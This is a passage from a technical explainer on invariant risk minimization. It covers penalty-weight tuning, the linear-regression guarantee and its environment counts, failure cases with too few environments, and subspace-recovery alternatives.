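| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 51.9 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 10.5 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

No finite λ gives exactly (1, 0). The penalty is a sum of squares, so its gradient is zero wherever the penalty is zero, but at (1, 0) the risk still decreases as b increases from 0. The sample code in the original paper multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000.

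Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied how a feature's weight responds to λ, using Landau's theory of phase transitions from physics. Their model writes the weight β of a feature as the product of two trained parameters and adds weight decay. For penalties that are quadratic in those parameters, they derived an exact finite strength at which the feature's weight becomes zero. They did not derive a critical strength of this kind for IRMv1, because its penalty has no quadratic term. They did derive the exact penalty for one feature X under squared error. Up to a constant factor, it is the average over environments of

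(E[X²]·β² − E[XY]·β)².

Their theory predicts that IRM can have non-monotonic paths and sharp drops at large λ, and their simulations showed non-monotonic paths.

Applying this formula with X2 as the only input shows how a sharp drop can happen. In IRMv1's units, the summed penalty is 0 at β = 0, rises to about 470 at β = 0.5 and falls back to 0.71 at β = 0.97. For small λ, the best β is close to 0.97. Once λ passes about 82, the global minimum jumps to a β near zero, because 0.71λ then exceeds the 58 units by which X2 reduces the risk. However, β ≈ 0.97 remains a local minimum for every larger λ, so gradient descent with small steps from the ERM solution would stay there.

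With both inputs available, the optimizer can go around this barrier by shifting weight to X1, so the path in the table is smooth. But there are still bad local minima at λ = 1,000,000, including two close to the zero rule, at about (−0.012, 0.006) and (0.012, −0.006), with a summed risk of almost 60.

The right λ also depends on the units of the target. Measuring Y and the predictions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the risk by 10,000 and the penalty by 100 million, so λ must be 10,000 times smaller to keep the same balance. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, also report scaling problems in a controlled study of IRMv1. They report that small changes to the optimal regressor can make the method unstable, and that it can then generalize worse than ERM.

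An analyst cannot use validation data from the training environments to choose λ in this example. Increasing λ always raises the risk in both environments, so validation error is lowest at λ = 0, which is ERM.

### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of data at each step, and the penalty needs some care here because it squares an expectation. For squared error, let g = 2Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y) be the gradient from one data point. The penalty is (E[g])². If ḡ is the average of g over a batch of n points, then

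E[ḡ²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)/n.

Squaring the batch average therefore overestimates the penalty, and by more for predictors with noisier gradients. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the average gradients ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ of two independent batches from the same environment. The product's expected value is E[ḡ₁]·E[ḡ₂] = (E[g])², so the estimate is unbiased. Their sample code shuffles an environment's data at each step and multiplies the average gradient of the even-numbered points by that of the odd-numbered ones. The formula in the text instead sums the products of paired points' gradients, so it needs to be divided by the number of pairs. A single product can be negative even though the penalty cannot, and the estimate remains noisy in small samples.

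### The 2019 synthetic experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the two-variable example, in which X1 and X2 are blocks of 10 inputs each. The weights from X1 to Y and from Y to X2 are random draws from a Gaussian distribution. A number e identifies each environment. There are three training environments, with e = 0.2, 2 and 5, and 1,000 samples from each. The experiment combines three choices, which makes eight set-ups:

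- **Noise.** Either the noise in Y has variance e² and the noise in X2 has variance 1, or the other way round.
- **Hidden causes.** Either there are none, or a hidden block of 10 variables influences X1, Y and X2.
- **Scrambling.** The method sees either the original inputs or a rotated version in which each input mixes causes and effects of Y.

The third version of the paper calls the noise "homoskedastic" when the variance in Y is e² and "heteroskedastic" when it is 1. These labels appear to be swapped, since homoskedastic noise normally has constant variance.

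The paper compares IRMv1 with ERM and ICP. After undoing any rotation, it measures the average squared error of the estimated weights on X1 and the size of the weights on X2, which should be zero. It reports that IRMv1 was the most accurate in all eight set-ups, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most inputs as causes, so its weights on X2 were small but its errors on X1 were large. Two of the choices put ICP at a disadvantage. Varying the noise in Y makes ICP reject the true parents, as in the running example, and after a rotation no subset of the observed inputs consists only of causes.

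The set-ups where the noise in Y varies and there are no hidden causes follow the running example closely, with s = e², and the algebra shows why so few environments can be enough for 20 inputs. Let a and b be vectors of 10 weights each, and let the inputs in X1 be independent with variance s. The condition in each environment still has the form sQ + |b|² = 0, where Q does not depend on s. Two values of s again force b = 0, so the penalty removes X2. The condition then reduces to a·(a − γ) = 0, where γ contains the true weights on X1. Its solutions form a sphere with zero and γ at opposite ends, and the risk is lowest at γ, so minimizing the risk term gives the true weights. The result relies on s changing the variances of X1 and of the noise in Y by the same factor, so it does not carry over to 20 arbitrary inputs.

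The experiment used the environment e = 5 to choose λ by cross-validation, and how well this works depends on the noise. When the noise in X2 has variance e², X2 is least reliable at e = 5, so validation there tends to select a large λ. When the noise in Y has variance e², X2 is relatively most useful at e = 5. In a one-dimensional version with unlimited data, validation would then select the smallest λ the analyst tries, so the outcome depends on the range of values tried.

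Słowik, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) published six low-dimensional linear problems as standard tests for methods meant to find invariant relations. In their first experiments, none of the three recent methods they tried passed all six.

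## The guarantee for linear regression: conditions and proof

In the two-variable example, two values of s were enough to single out "predict X1", but the algebra depended on how that example is built. To trust an invariant predictor more generally, we need to know when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across unseen ones. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), lists two requirements. Some relation must hold in every environment, and the training environments must be numerous and diverse enough to rule out relations that hold only in some. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues makes these requirements precise for linear regression.

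### The assumptions

The theorem describes every environment by the same two equations:

Y = γ·Z1 + ε

X = S(Z1, Z2)

Z1 contains c hidden variables with a stable relation to the target, which this section calls causes for short. Z2 contains q other hidden variables, and X contains the d inputs that the analyst observes. The coefficients γ and the matrix S stay fixed, while the distributions of Z1, Z2 and ε may change between environments. The theorem assumes that:

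- Y is linear in Z1, apart from the noise ε.
- The noise has mean zero and is independent of Z1. It may correlate with Z2 in any way, and differently in each environment.
- X is a linear mixture of Z1 and Z2, so S is a matrix with d rows and c + q columns.
- Some matrix T with c rows and d columns recovers the causes, meaning that TX = Z1 whatever values Z2 takes.
- The representation Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r > 0.
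- The training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, a diversity condition explained below.

The two-variable example fits this model with Z1 = X1, Z2 = X2 and no mixing. Measurement error would break the assumption that T exists. Suppose the analyst sees X1 only with added noise of variance 1. The slope of Y on this noisy reading is s/(s + 1), which is 10/11 in one training environment and 20/21 in the other, so the stable relation no longer appears in the data.

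These assumptions are weaker than those under which Peters and colleagues proved that ICP finds all the parents. They don't require Gaussian data, environments that come from particular interventions, or a causal graph. The mixing matrix also allows for scrambled inputs like those in the 2019 experiment.

Since TX = Z1, we can write the target in terms of the observed inputs:

Y = g·X + ε, with g = Tᵀγ.

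In this setting, g·X is the causal rule. Introducing g also fixes a dimension mismatch in the third version of the paper, where γ has c entries but the proof multiplies it by X, which has d. That proof also uses an older row-vector notation, E[XᵀX], for the matrix that appears as E[XXᵀ] in the main text. Neither slip affects the argument.

### Linear general position

As before, let M_e = E[XXᵀ] in environment e. The training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and if, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

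q_e = M_e x − E[Xε], one for each training environment,

span more than d − r dimensions.

In terms of gradients, the condition requires that, at every linear rule other than the causal one, the risk gradients from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions. To see this, take a linear rule v·X and set x = v − g. Because E[XY] = M_e g + E[Xε], we get q_e = M_e v − E[XY], which is half the gradient of the risk at v.

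A representation Φ of rank r discards d − r dimensions, and w can be optimal on top of Φ in every training environment only if all the gradients lie in those dimensions. General position makes this impossible for any rule except the causal rule g. The definition leaves out x = 0, which corresponds to g, because a representation of rank r can elicit g only if the gradients at g fit into d − r dimensions.

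### The proof

Suppose that Φ has rank r and that w is optimal on top of Φ in every training environment. Write v = Φᵀw.

1. Optimality means that the normal equations hold: ΦM_e v = ΦE[XY] for every training environment.
2. Substituting E[XY] = M_e g + E[Xε] gives Φ(M_e(v − g) − E[Xε]) = 0, so Φ maps every q_e to zero.
3. The nullspace of Φ has d − r dimensions, so the vectors q_e span at most d − r dimensions.
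4. If v differed from g, then x = v − g would be non-zero, and by general position the vectors q_e would span more than d − r dimensions. This is a contradiction, so v = g.

The printed proof stops here, but one more line shows that this predictor is also invariant in unseen environments. When g·X is the only feature, its best coefficient in an environment is 1 if E[(g·X)(Y − g·X)] = 0. Since g·X = γ·Z1 and Y − g·X = ε, the left-hand side is γ·E[Z1ε], which is zero in every environment that follows the two equations.

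The argument uses the independence of ε and Z1 only in the last line, where it needs only E[Z1ε] = 0. The theorem therefore holds as long as the noise is uncorrelated with the causes. Independence also implies that γ·Z1 is the mean of Y given Z1, so no nonlinear function of Z1 can predict Y better.

If the noise correlates with the causes, the theorem can rule out every useful representation. In the earlier example with a hidden common cause, the single input X has a least-squares slope of 1.5 in one environment and 1.1 in another, while its coefficient in the equation for Y is 1. Here q_e is 2x − 1 in one environment and 10x − 1 in the other. No x makes both zero, so general position of degree 1 holds. Steps 1 to 4 then leave a slope of 1 as the only candidate, but this slope is optimal in neither environment, so the only invariant representation is the zero representation.

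Arjovsky and colleagues state the conclusion for the representation Φ itself, which is slightly too strong. Suppose that X2 is noise unrelated to X1 and Y in two training environments, but becomes an effect of Y at test time. The representation Φ that keeps both inputs has rank 2, and w = (1, 0) is optimal on it in training. The two environments also satisfy general position of degree 2. At test time, the best regression on the same two features puts weight on X2, so Φ no longer elicits an invariant predictor. The rule "predict X1" is still invariant, but showing this requires the representation that keeps only X1.

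### Where the environment count comes from

The term d/r comes from a dimension count. Let m be the number of training environments, and write the vectors q_e as the rows of an m × d matrix. As x varies over its d dimensions, this matrix moves through a set of at most d dimensions. Restricting an m × d matrix to rank d − r takes r(m − d + r) independent equations. A d-dimensional set generally misses a set defined by more than d equations, just as two curves in three-dimensional space usually miss each other. So we need

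r(m − d + r) > d, which is the same as m > d − r + d/r.

Theorem 10 of the paper makes "generally" precise. For any fixed values of the vectors E[Xε], if there are enough environments, the collections of matrices M_e that violate general position have measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore satisfy it with probability one. The proof uses the fact that, for any non-zero x and any vector y, some symmetric matrix maps x to y, so changing M_e can move q_e in every direction. Thom's transversality theorem, from differential topology, then implies that the two sets meet only if their dimensions allow it.

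For d = 25 inputs, the condition gives these numbers:

| Rank r | d − r + d/r | Fewest environments | Dimensions the gradients must span | Most dimensions E[Xε] may span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 6.25 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The definition requires "more than" d − r + d/r environments, while the theorem requires "at least" d − r + d/r. These conditions differ when d − r + d/r is a whole number. For d = 25 and r = 5, the definition requires 26 environments and the theorem 25. The stricter condition applies because the theorem also assumes general position. With exactly 25 environments, restricting the rank to 20 takes 25 equations and x has 25 dimensions, so the two sets may meet at isolated points.

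Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. Their synthetic experiment had 20 inputs and three training environments, whereas the condition at r = 1 would have required 40 environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the conditions as an upper bound on the number of environments needed and derives a sharper count for a Gaussian classification model.

### The rank is not a free choice

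Representations of higher rank need fewer environments, as the lower rows of the table show, and Arjovsky and colleagues call this encouraging. But the data limit the rank, as shown in the last column. At the causal rule, the gradient of the risk is −2E[Xε]. By the orthogonality theorem from the previous section, the nullspace of Φ must contain this vector for every training environment. If these vectors span k dimensions, any representation that elicits the causal rule has rank at most d − k.

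This maximum is attainable because each vector E[Xε] is orthogonal to g, since g·E[Xε] = γ·E[Z1ε] = 0. Φ can therefore discard exactly the k dimensions these vectors span and still keep g.

A representation can have rank r = 25 only if no input correlates with the noise in any training environment. Pooled least squares then returns the causal rule, so IRM isn't needed in the case in the table that requires the fewest environments. Suppose the 25 inputs are 5 causes and 20 effects of Y, and the strengths of the effects vary independently over many environments. Then k = 20, the rank is at most 5, and the theorem requires at least 26 environments. If the effects keep fixed proportions to one another, then k = 1 and a representation can have rank 24. Three environments could then be enough, provided they differ enough in other respects to satisfy the condition at degree 24.

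Adding environments can also lower the available rank. If the vectors E[Xε] from all m environments are linearly independent, the rank is at most d − m. For that rank, the theorem requires more than m + d/(d − m) environments, which always exceeds the m available. The theorem can apply only if the number of environments exceeds the dimension of the space spanned by the vectors E[Xε] by more than d/r.

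IRMv1 searches over single features, so r = 1 is the case closest to it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the theorem in this form, with a non-zero single-feature Φ and the scalar w fixed at 1. The same predictor may have a representation of higher rank, which could reduce the required number of environments. The highest possible rank is d minus the number of dimensions spanned by the training environments' gradients at the learned rule. With 25 inputs and 30 environments whose gradients span 20 dimensions, this rank is 5 and the theorem requires at least 26 environments, so there are enough. With 15 environments whose gradients span 15 dimensions, the rank is 10 and the theorem requires at least 18, so there are too few. General position is harder to check because it concerns every possible rule, not only the learned one.

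### The two-variable example fails the condition

In the two-variable example, g = (1, 0) and E[Xε] = (0, s), so no representation that elicits "predict X1" has a rank above 1. At r = 1, the condition requires at least four environments, and the gradients must span both dimensions at every rule other than "predict X1". At the zero rule we get

q_e = −E[XY] = −(s, 2s),

which lies on the same line for every s. Collecting more values of s adds environments but no new direction, so the example never meets the condition. The cause is the feature 2X1 − X2 from the previous section, which is uncorrelated with Y at every value of s.

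The theorem's conclusion also fails for the feature Φ = 2X1 − X2. The regression w = 0 is optimal at s = 10 and s = 20, but in the reversed environment the feature's covariance with Y is 2s + 2s = 4s, so w = 0 is no longer optimal. IRM still selects the right predictor, because this representation leads only to the zero predictor, which the risk term rules out.

The example does satisfy the condition at r = 2. Two environments are enough, and the condition requires only that no single rule make both gradients vanish. In each environment the gradient vanishes only at the least-squares solution, which changes with s. But no invariant representation of rank 2 exists here, so the theorem holds at this degree but gives no guarantee about the predictor we want.

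This does not contradict Theorem 10. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three free entries, and the exceptional set has measure zero when all three can vary freely in each environment. In the example, s determines all three, so the possible matrices form a curve in a three-dimensional space. A curve has measure zero in that space, so all of it can lie in the exceptional set. With 25 inputs, M_e has 325 free entries, and interventions that change only a few parameters of a structural equation model reach a small part of the 325-dimensional space.

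Redundant inputs give another structured family of cases where the condition fails. If the data contain one length in both metres and centimetres, some non-zero x satisfies M_e x = 0 in every environment. Then q_e = −E[Xε], and these vectors span at most d − r dimensions whenever the causal rule has a representation of rank r, so the condition fails at every rank where it would be useful. This failure is harmless because two rules that differ by such an x always make the same predictions.

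**Adding the reversed meter.** Suppose the analyst also has training data with the third equation reversed, at both s = 10 and s = 20. E[XY] now points along (1, 2) in two of the four environments and along (1, −2) in the other two, so the condition no longer fails at the zero rule. It still fails at the rule 2X1, where q_e = (s, 0) in all four environments. The second entry is zero because X1 and N_Y have the same variance.

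The rule 2X1 isn't invariant, though, because any rank-one representation that maps this gradient to zero must discard X1, which the rule needs. Checking the other cases shows that "predict X1" is the only predictor that a rank-one representation makes invariant in these four environments, so the theorem's conclusion holds even though its condition does not.

The proof is loose because it ignores the fact that v = Φᵀw must be orthogonal to the nullspace of Φ. At r = 1, v is invariant exactly when the gradients at v all lie in the hyperplane orthogonal to v, but general position rules out their lying in any common hyperplane. The orthogonality gives m equations, v·q_e = 0, in the d entries of v. A similar dimension count shows that, if the environments vary freely, zero and g are the only solutions once m exceeds d. For 25 inputs, 26 environments are then enough, instead of 50.

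**Environments that meet the condition.** Letting the variances and the third equation change separately is enough to satisfy the condition at r = 1 with the minimum of four environments. In the following set, N2 always has variance 1:

| Environment | Variance of X1 | Variance of N_Y | Equation for X2 | q_e at the rule aX1 + bX2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | N2 | (a − 1, b) |
| B | 2 | 1 | N2 | (2(a − 1), b) |
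| C | 1 | 1 | Y + N2 | (a + b − 1, a + 3b − 2) |
| D | 1 | 2 | Y + N2 | (a + b − 1, a + 4b − 3) |

If a ≠ 1 and b ≠ 0, the vectors from A and B are not parallel. If b = 0 and a ≠ 1, A gives (a − 1, 0), while the second entries from C and D are a − 2 and a − 3, which cannot both be zero. If a = 1 and b ≠ 0, A gives (0, b), while the first entry from C is b. The vectors therefore span both dimensions everywhere except at "predict X1", and the theorem applies.

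### From invariance to a bounded OOD risk

An invariant predictor can still have a high risk in unseen environments. The error of the causal rule is always ε, so its OOD risk is again the largest noise variance that may occur. Theorem 9 does not bound that variance, so the bound has to come from the definition of a valid environment.

For other losses and nonlinear predictors, Arjovsky's thesis proves a more general bound under these assumptions:

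- The loss never exceeds a constant C.
- At every feature value, the distributions of Y in any two environments differ by at most δ_INV in total variation, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event.
- At every feature value, the expected training loss is at most δ_ERR.

The risk in any test environment is then at most

δ_ERR + C·δ_INV.

At any fixed feature value, changing the distribution of Y from training to test can raise the expected loss by at most C·δ_INV. Averaging over the feature values in the test environment gives the bound. The training loss has to be small at every feature value, not only on average, because difficult values may be more common at test time.

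This bound is not much help for the running example, because squared error has no upper limit C unless the targets and predictions are bounded. It also compares whole distributions, not just means. Given X1, the distributions of Y at s = 10 and s = 20 have the same mean but differ by about 0.17 in total variation.

The linear guarantee also covers inputs far outside the range of the training data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that bounded inputs can satisfy general position. Dividing M_e and E[Xε] in one environment by the same positive number only rescales q_e, so the vectors still span the same space. One can therefore shrink the moments to a fixed size and construct bounded variables with those moments. IRM still recovers a rule that works on unbounded test inputs, because a linear rule has the same coefficients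 everywhere. Classification lacks this guarantee when the training and test inputs do not overlap.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to any predictor that a rank-r representation makes exactly invariant in training, but it doesn't guarantee that IRM will return one. The IRM objective doesn't constrain the representation's rank, so its solution may be obtainable only from representations of lower rank than the degree at which the condition holds. The minimum-risk solution could then rely on spurious features and be invariant only in training.

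General position of degree 1 closes this gap. If the gradients span all d dimensions at every wrong rule, they also span more than d − r dimensions for any larger r, and the required number of environments is highest at r = 1. Every non-zero representation that is invariant in training then leads to the causal rule. The zero representation has a higher training risk unless g·X is zero, so the exact solution of IRM is the causal rule. In environments A to D, IRM therefore selects "predict X1".

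That result concerns the exact solution of the constrained problem. It doesn't show that gradient descent on IRMv1 finds this solution, and even the two-variable example has bad local minima when the penalty weight is large. It also doesn't cover finite samples. Lopez-Paz calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified" because the analyst sees only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each.

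Small errors matter because the theorem assumes exact invariance. The exact constraint doesn't tolerate a slightly wrong model, although Arjovsky and colleagues argue that IRM should, because it depends smoothly on the covariances of the training environments. If X1 is the only input and its slope is 1 at s = 10 and 1.01 at s = 20, only the zero rule satisfies the constraint in both environments, so exact IRM always predicts zero. A slope difference of 0.01 is also well within the sampling error of a thousand data points.

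IRMv1 is less sensitive to small violations at moderate values of λ. In this example, the slope that globally minimizes its objective stays close to 1 until λ reaches about 935, then jumps to near zero. Theorem 9 gives no way to choose a tolerance for small violations and no bound on the resulting error.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) restates the result without most of these qualifications. It asserts that, given a structural causal model and sufficiently diverse environments, any solution of the IRM objective recovers a sufficient statistic for the causal features. The proposition includes no rank condition and no required number of environments. Its one-sentence proof cites "Theorem 1" of the 2019 paper, but the third version of that paper has no Theorem 1, only an Example 1, which is the two-variable example.

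The conclusion is also stronger than that of Theorem 9, if we take "sufficient statistic" to mean that the representation retains everything about the causal features. Let Y = A + B + N_Y, where A and B are independent observed causes. A representation that keeps only A + B leads to the same predictor, with the same risk, as one that keeps both A and B, so it is an equally good solution of IRM. But the sum does not determine A and B individually. Theorem 9 identifies only the combination g·X that predicts Y.

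In the same paper, Fokoué runs four simulations, on spurious features, treatment effects and reward models, but he does not train a model with IRM in any of them. One open problem he lists is how many environments, and how many samples from each, IRM needs to identify the causal features.

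## How many environments are needed

The count d − r + d/r is an upper bound on the number of environments needed, so it doesn't show that IRM fails with fewer. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that IRM can fail with too few environments, using a classification model simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, the number of environments IRM needs depends on the number of spurious features.

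### The model

The target is a label Y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The label generates two groups of hidden features:

Z_c = Y·μ_c + noise of variance σ_c² (d_c invariant features)

Z_e = Y·μ_e + noise of variance σ_e² (d_e spurious features)

All the noise is Gaussian and independent. The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² vary. The analyst has unlimited data from each environment and observes X, a linear mixture of both groups from which a linear map can recover them.

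The loss is logistic loss, which scores the predicted log-odds of the label. If a feature has mean Y·m and variance v given the label, its best coefficient in the log-odds is 2m/v. The invariant features therefore have the same best coefficients, 2μ_c/σ_c², in every environment. The paper calls the resulting classifier the optimal invariant predictor. Here the label generates even the invariant features, whereas in the regression theorem the stable features were causes of Y.

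### Too few environments

Suppose there are at most d_e training environments and their means μ_e are linearly independent. We can then find a direction p of length 1 and a positive number k such that

p·μ_e = k·σ_e² in every training environment.

Finding p means solving one linear equation per environment, with d_e unknowns. Given the label, p·Z_e has mean Y·k·σ_e² and variance σ_e², so its best coefficient is 2k in every training environment. The representation that keeps Z_c and p·Z_e therefore satisfies the IRM constraint. Because p·Z_e carries extra information about the label, this representation also has lower training risk than Z_c alone, so the exact solution of IRM uses spurious features.

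The smallest interesting case has two spurious features with unit variance, and training means (2, 1) and (1, 2). The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 gives 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 for both, so p·Z_e looks perfectly stable. In a third environment with mean (−1, −2), it has mean −2.12 times the label. With equally common classes and one invariant feature of mean 1 and variance 1, the accuracies are:

| Features used | Mean (2, 1) | Mean (1, 2) | Mean (−1, −2) |
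|---|---|---|---|
| Z_c | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| p·Z_e | 98.3% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Z_c and p·Z_e | 99.0% | 99.0% | 6.8% |

If the two training environments contribute equal amounts of data, ERM does no better than IRM, because pooled logistic regression returns the same rule as IRM, the one in the last row.

This construction also works for regression. Let Y = X1 + N_Y, where both terms have variance 1, and let the two effects of Y be μ_e·Y plus noise of variance 1. The feature that p extracts is again 2.12·Y plus noise in both training environments, so the best regression on it and X1 is the same in both. That regression has a risk of 0.18 in training, compared with 1 for predicting X1, but its risk rises to 6.1 in the third environment. The same argument works for any number of effects, as long as there are no more training environments than effects and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent.

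### Enough environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also proves that, with more than d_e environments, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. This holds if the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, one on the variances and one requiring that no mean μ_e is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1).

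To see where the threshold comes from, take a single feature a·Z_c + b·Z_e and fix its coefficient at 1. This coefficient is optimal if the variance of the feature is twice its mean, which gives

2b·μ_e − σ_e²·|b|² = σ_c²·|a|² − 2a·μ_c.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the environment, so the left-hand side must be constant too. If all the variances σ_e² are equal, b·μ_e must be constant, so b is orthogonal to every difference between two means. With d_e + 1 means in general position, these differences span all d_e dimensions, so b = 0. In the two-dimensional case, adding the third environment to the training data requires 2b₁ + b₂ = b₁ + 2b₂ = −b₁ − 2b₂, which only b = 0 satisfies.

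Unequal variances raise the requirement by one environment, though the paper's statement of the threshold obscures this. In one example, the single spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The single invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, as before. The log-odds rule 2.41·Z_c + Z_e then has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the second. Its variance is twice its mean in both, so it satisfies the constraint. It is 90 and 93 percent accurate in the two environments, compared with 84 percent for the invariant predictor, and IRM selects it. If the second environment's spurious mean changes sign at test time, the rule's accuracy falls to 56 percent.

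The theorem's condition on the variances excludes this example. But with exactly d_e + 1 environments whose means are in general position, no choice of variances satisfies that condition. The paper describes the exceptions as having measure zero, which is correct for d_e + 2 or more environments. The pairs (μ_e, σ_e²) then generally span enough directions to force b = 0, and the same argument applies to representations with several features.

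For 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, the general position count at rank 5 requires more than 25 environments, so at least 26. The Gaussian model requires at least 21, or 22 if the variances differ. (The paper gives the older requirement as more than d_e + d_e/d_c, which is 24 here, one less than the formula gives.) The newer count doesn't depend on the number of observed inputs, so 21 or 22 environments are still enough if the same 25 features generate an image with 10,000 pixels.

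The positive result does not carry over unchanged to regression, because under squared error the condition contains the square of b·μ_e and can have additional solutions. In the regression version of the two-dimensional case, training on all three environments still leaves an invariant rule with weight 5/14 on X1 and weights 6/14 and −3/14 on the two effects. IRM still selects "predict X1" because its summed training risk is 3, compared with 3.64 for this rule. The "more than d_e" requirement is therefore a theorem about this classification model, but only a lower limit for regression in cases like the one above.

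### How strong the spurious solution can be

A spurious feature that adds only a little information would do limited damage, but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that the effect can be large. With at most d_e environments and independent means, the single feature p·Z_e satisfies the IRM constraint on its own. With equally common classes, it makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

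k·σ_e > |μ_c|/σ_c.

Both sides measure the distance between the class means relative to the noise. In the two-dimensional case, they are 2.12 and 1.

The paper's simulations estimate how often this happens. With randomly drawn means and unit variance, the left-hand side stays close to √(d_e − E), where E is the number of training environments. For invariant features drawn from a standard Gaussian, the right-hand side is about √d_c. The spurious-only predictor therefore does better until E reaches roughly d_e − d_c. With 20 spurious and 5 invariant features, an analyst would need about 15 environments before the invariant predictor even had the lower training error.

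The paper also tests the threshold by training with the IRM objective on data with 3 invariant and 6 spurious features. The invariant features alone allow 71.9 percent accuracy, and adding the spurious ones raises it to 99.8 percent when the test data resemble the training data. The experiment then reverses the spurious means at test time. Over five runs, IRM behaved essentially like ERM with up to six environments and did much better under reversal with more than six. It occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that the optimizer can miss.

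These results took careful tuning, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were well chosen. The experiment used one setting that worked reasonably across all five runs. The experiment therefore supports the threshold as a description of the objective, but it doesn't show that an analyst with 21 environments could expect IRM to work without such tuning.

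If the features are a nonlinear function of the inputs, having more environments than the threshold no longer helps. The paper constructs a representation that keeps only Z_c when Z_e is near a training mean and keeps all the features otherwise. It differs from the invariant predictor on a fraction of the training data that shrinks exponentially with d_e. With 100 spurious features and balls of squared radius 200 around the means, that fraction is at most about four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty is on the order of the fraction squared. In a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, the representation uses the spurious features on almost every point and matches ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97 percent. The theorem proves that this low-penalty solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it.

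### Algorithms that need fewer environments

IRM uses only the relation between the features and the label. In the Gaussian model, the distribution of Z_c given the label is also the same in every environment, which other algorithms can exploit. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proposed two such algorithms, which find the directions in which the inputs change across environments, discard them, and run ERM on the rest.

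ISR-Mean first averages the inputs of the positive examples in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only because of the spurious features. With d_e + 1 environments whose means are in general position, these differences span the entire spurious part of the input space. The algorithm finds this subspace with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions of greatest variation, and keeps only the directions orthogonal to it.

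ISR-Mean needs as many environments as the IRM threshold but requires no condition on the variances. In the example where IRM selected 2.41·Z_c + Z_e, the two averages differ only in Z_e, so ISR-Mean discards that feature and succeeds. It also avoids the local minima of IRMv1 because it uses principal component analysis and logistic regression, which standard methods solve reliably.

**ISR-Cov** compares covariance matrices instead. The covariance of the positive examples contains the same contribution from Z_c in every environment, plus σ_e² times a fixed matrix that depends only on how the spurious features enter the inputs. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's leaves a multiple of that fixed matrix. If σ_e² differs between them, two environments are enough, however many spurious features there are. This requires the assumption that all spurious noise scales together.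 If the variances are nearly equal, sampling error can hide the difference, so a more robust version of the algorithm combines several pairs of environments.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends the first algorithm to several classes. Each class provides its own set of averages, so k classes reduce the number of environments needed to ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1. Its experiments include classification tasks from the linear test problems of Aubin, Słowik, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021). With 5 invariant features, 5 spurious features and 10,000 samples per environment, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor once there were more than five environments. IRM needed more environments on the tasks closest to the Gaussian model.

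They also applied the algorithms to features from trained neural networks, where the theorems don't hold. On a set of bird photographs in which the background correlates with the type of bird, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 62.9 percent with ERM, 76.1 percent with ISR-Mean and 82.5 percent with ISR-Cov.

**Iterative Feature Matching** allows more complicated spurious noise. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, let the covariance of the spurious features in each environment be an arbitrary matrix plus an independent random one. The algorithm works in rounds:

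1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of directions in which the features have the same second moments, given the label, throughout the group.
3. Discard the other directions, and repeat until only the known number of invariant features remains.

A direction containing spurious features might match by coincidence in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in a new one. With high probability, each round therefore removes at least a constant fraction of the remaining spurious directions. If each round removes half, 32 directions shrink to one after five rounds. The total number of environments thus grows with the logarithm of d_e, apart from further logarithmic factors not specified in the theorem.

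Chen and colleagues prove that IRM still fails with random covariances when there are at most d_e environments with independent means, because some spurious feature has the same best coefficient in all of them. They also prove that any linear classifier with high enough accuracy in all those training environments is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means are reversed. In their simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, Iterative Feature Matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared with the same number of environments.

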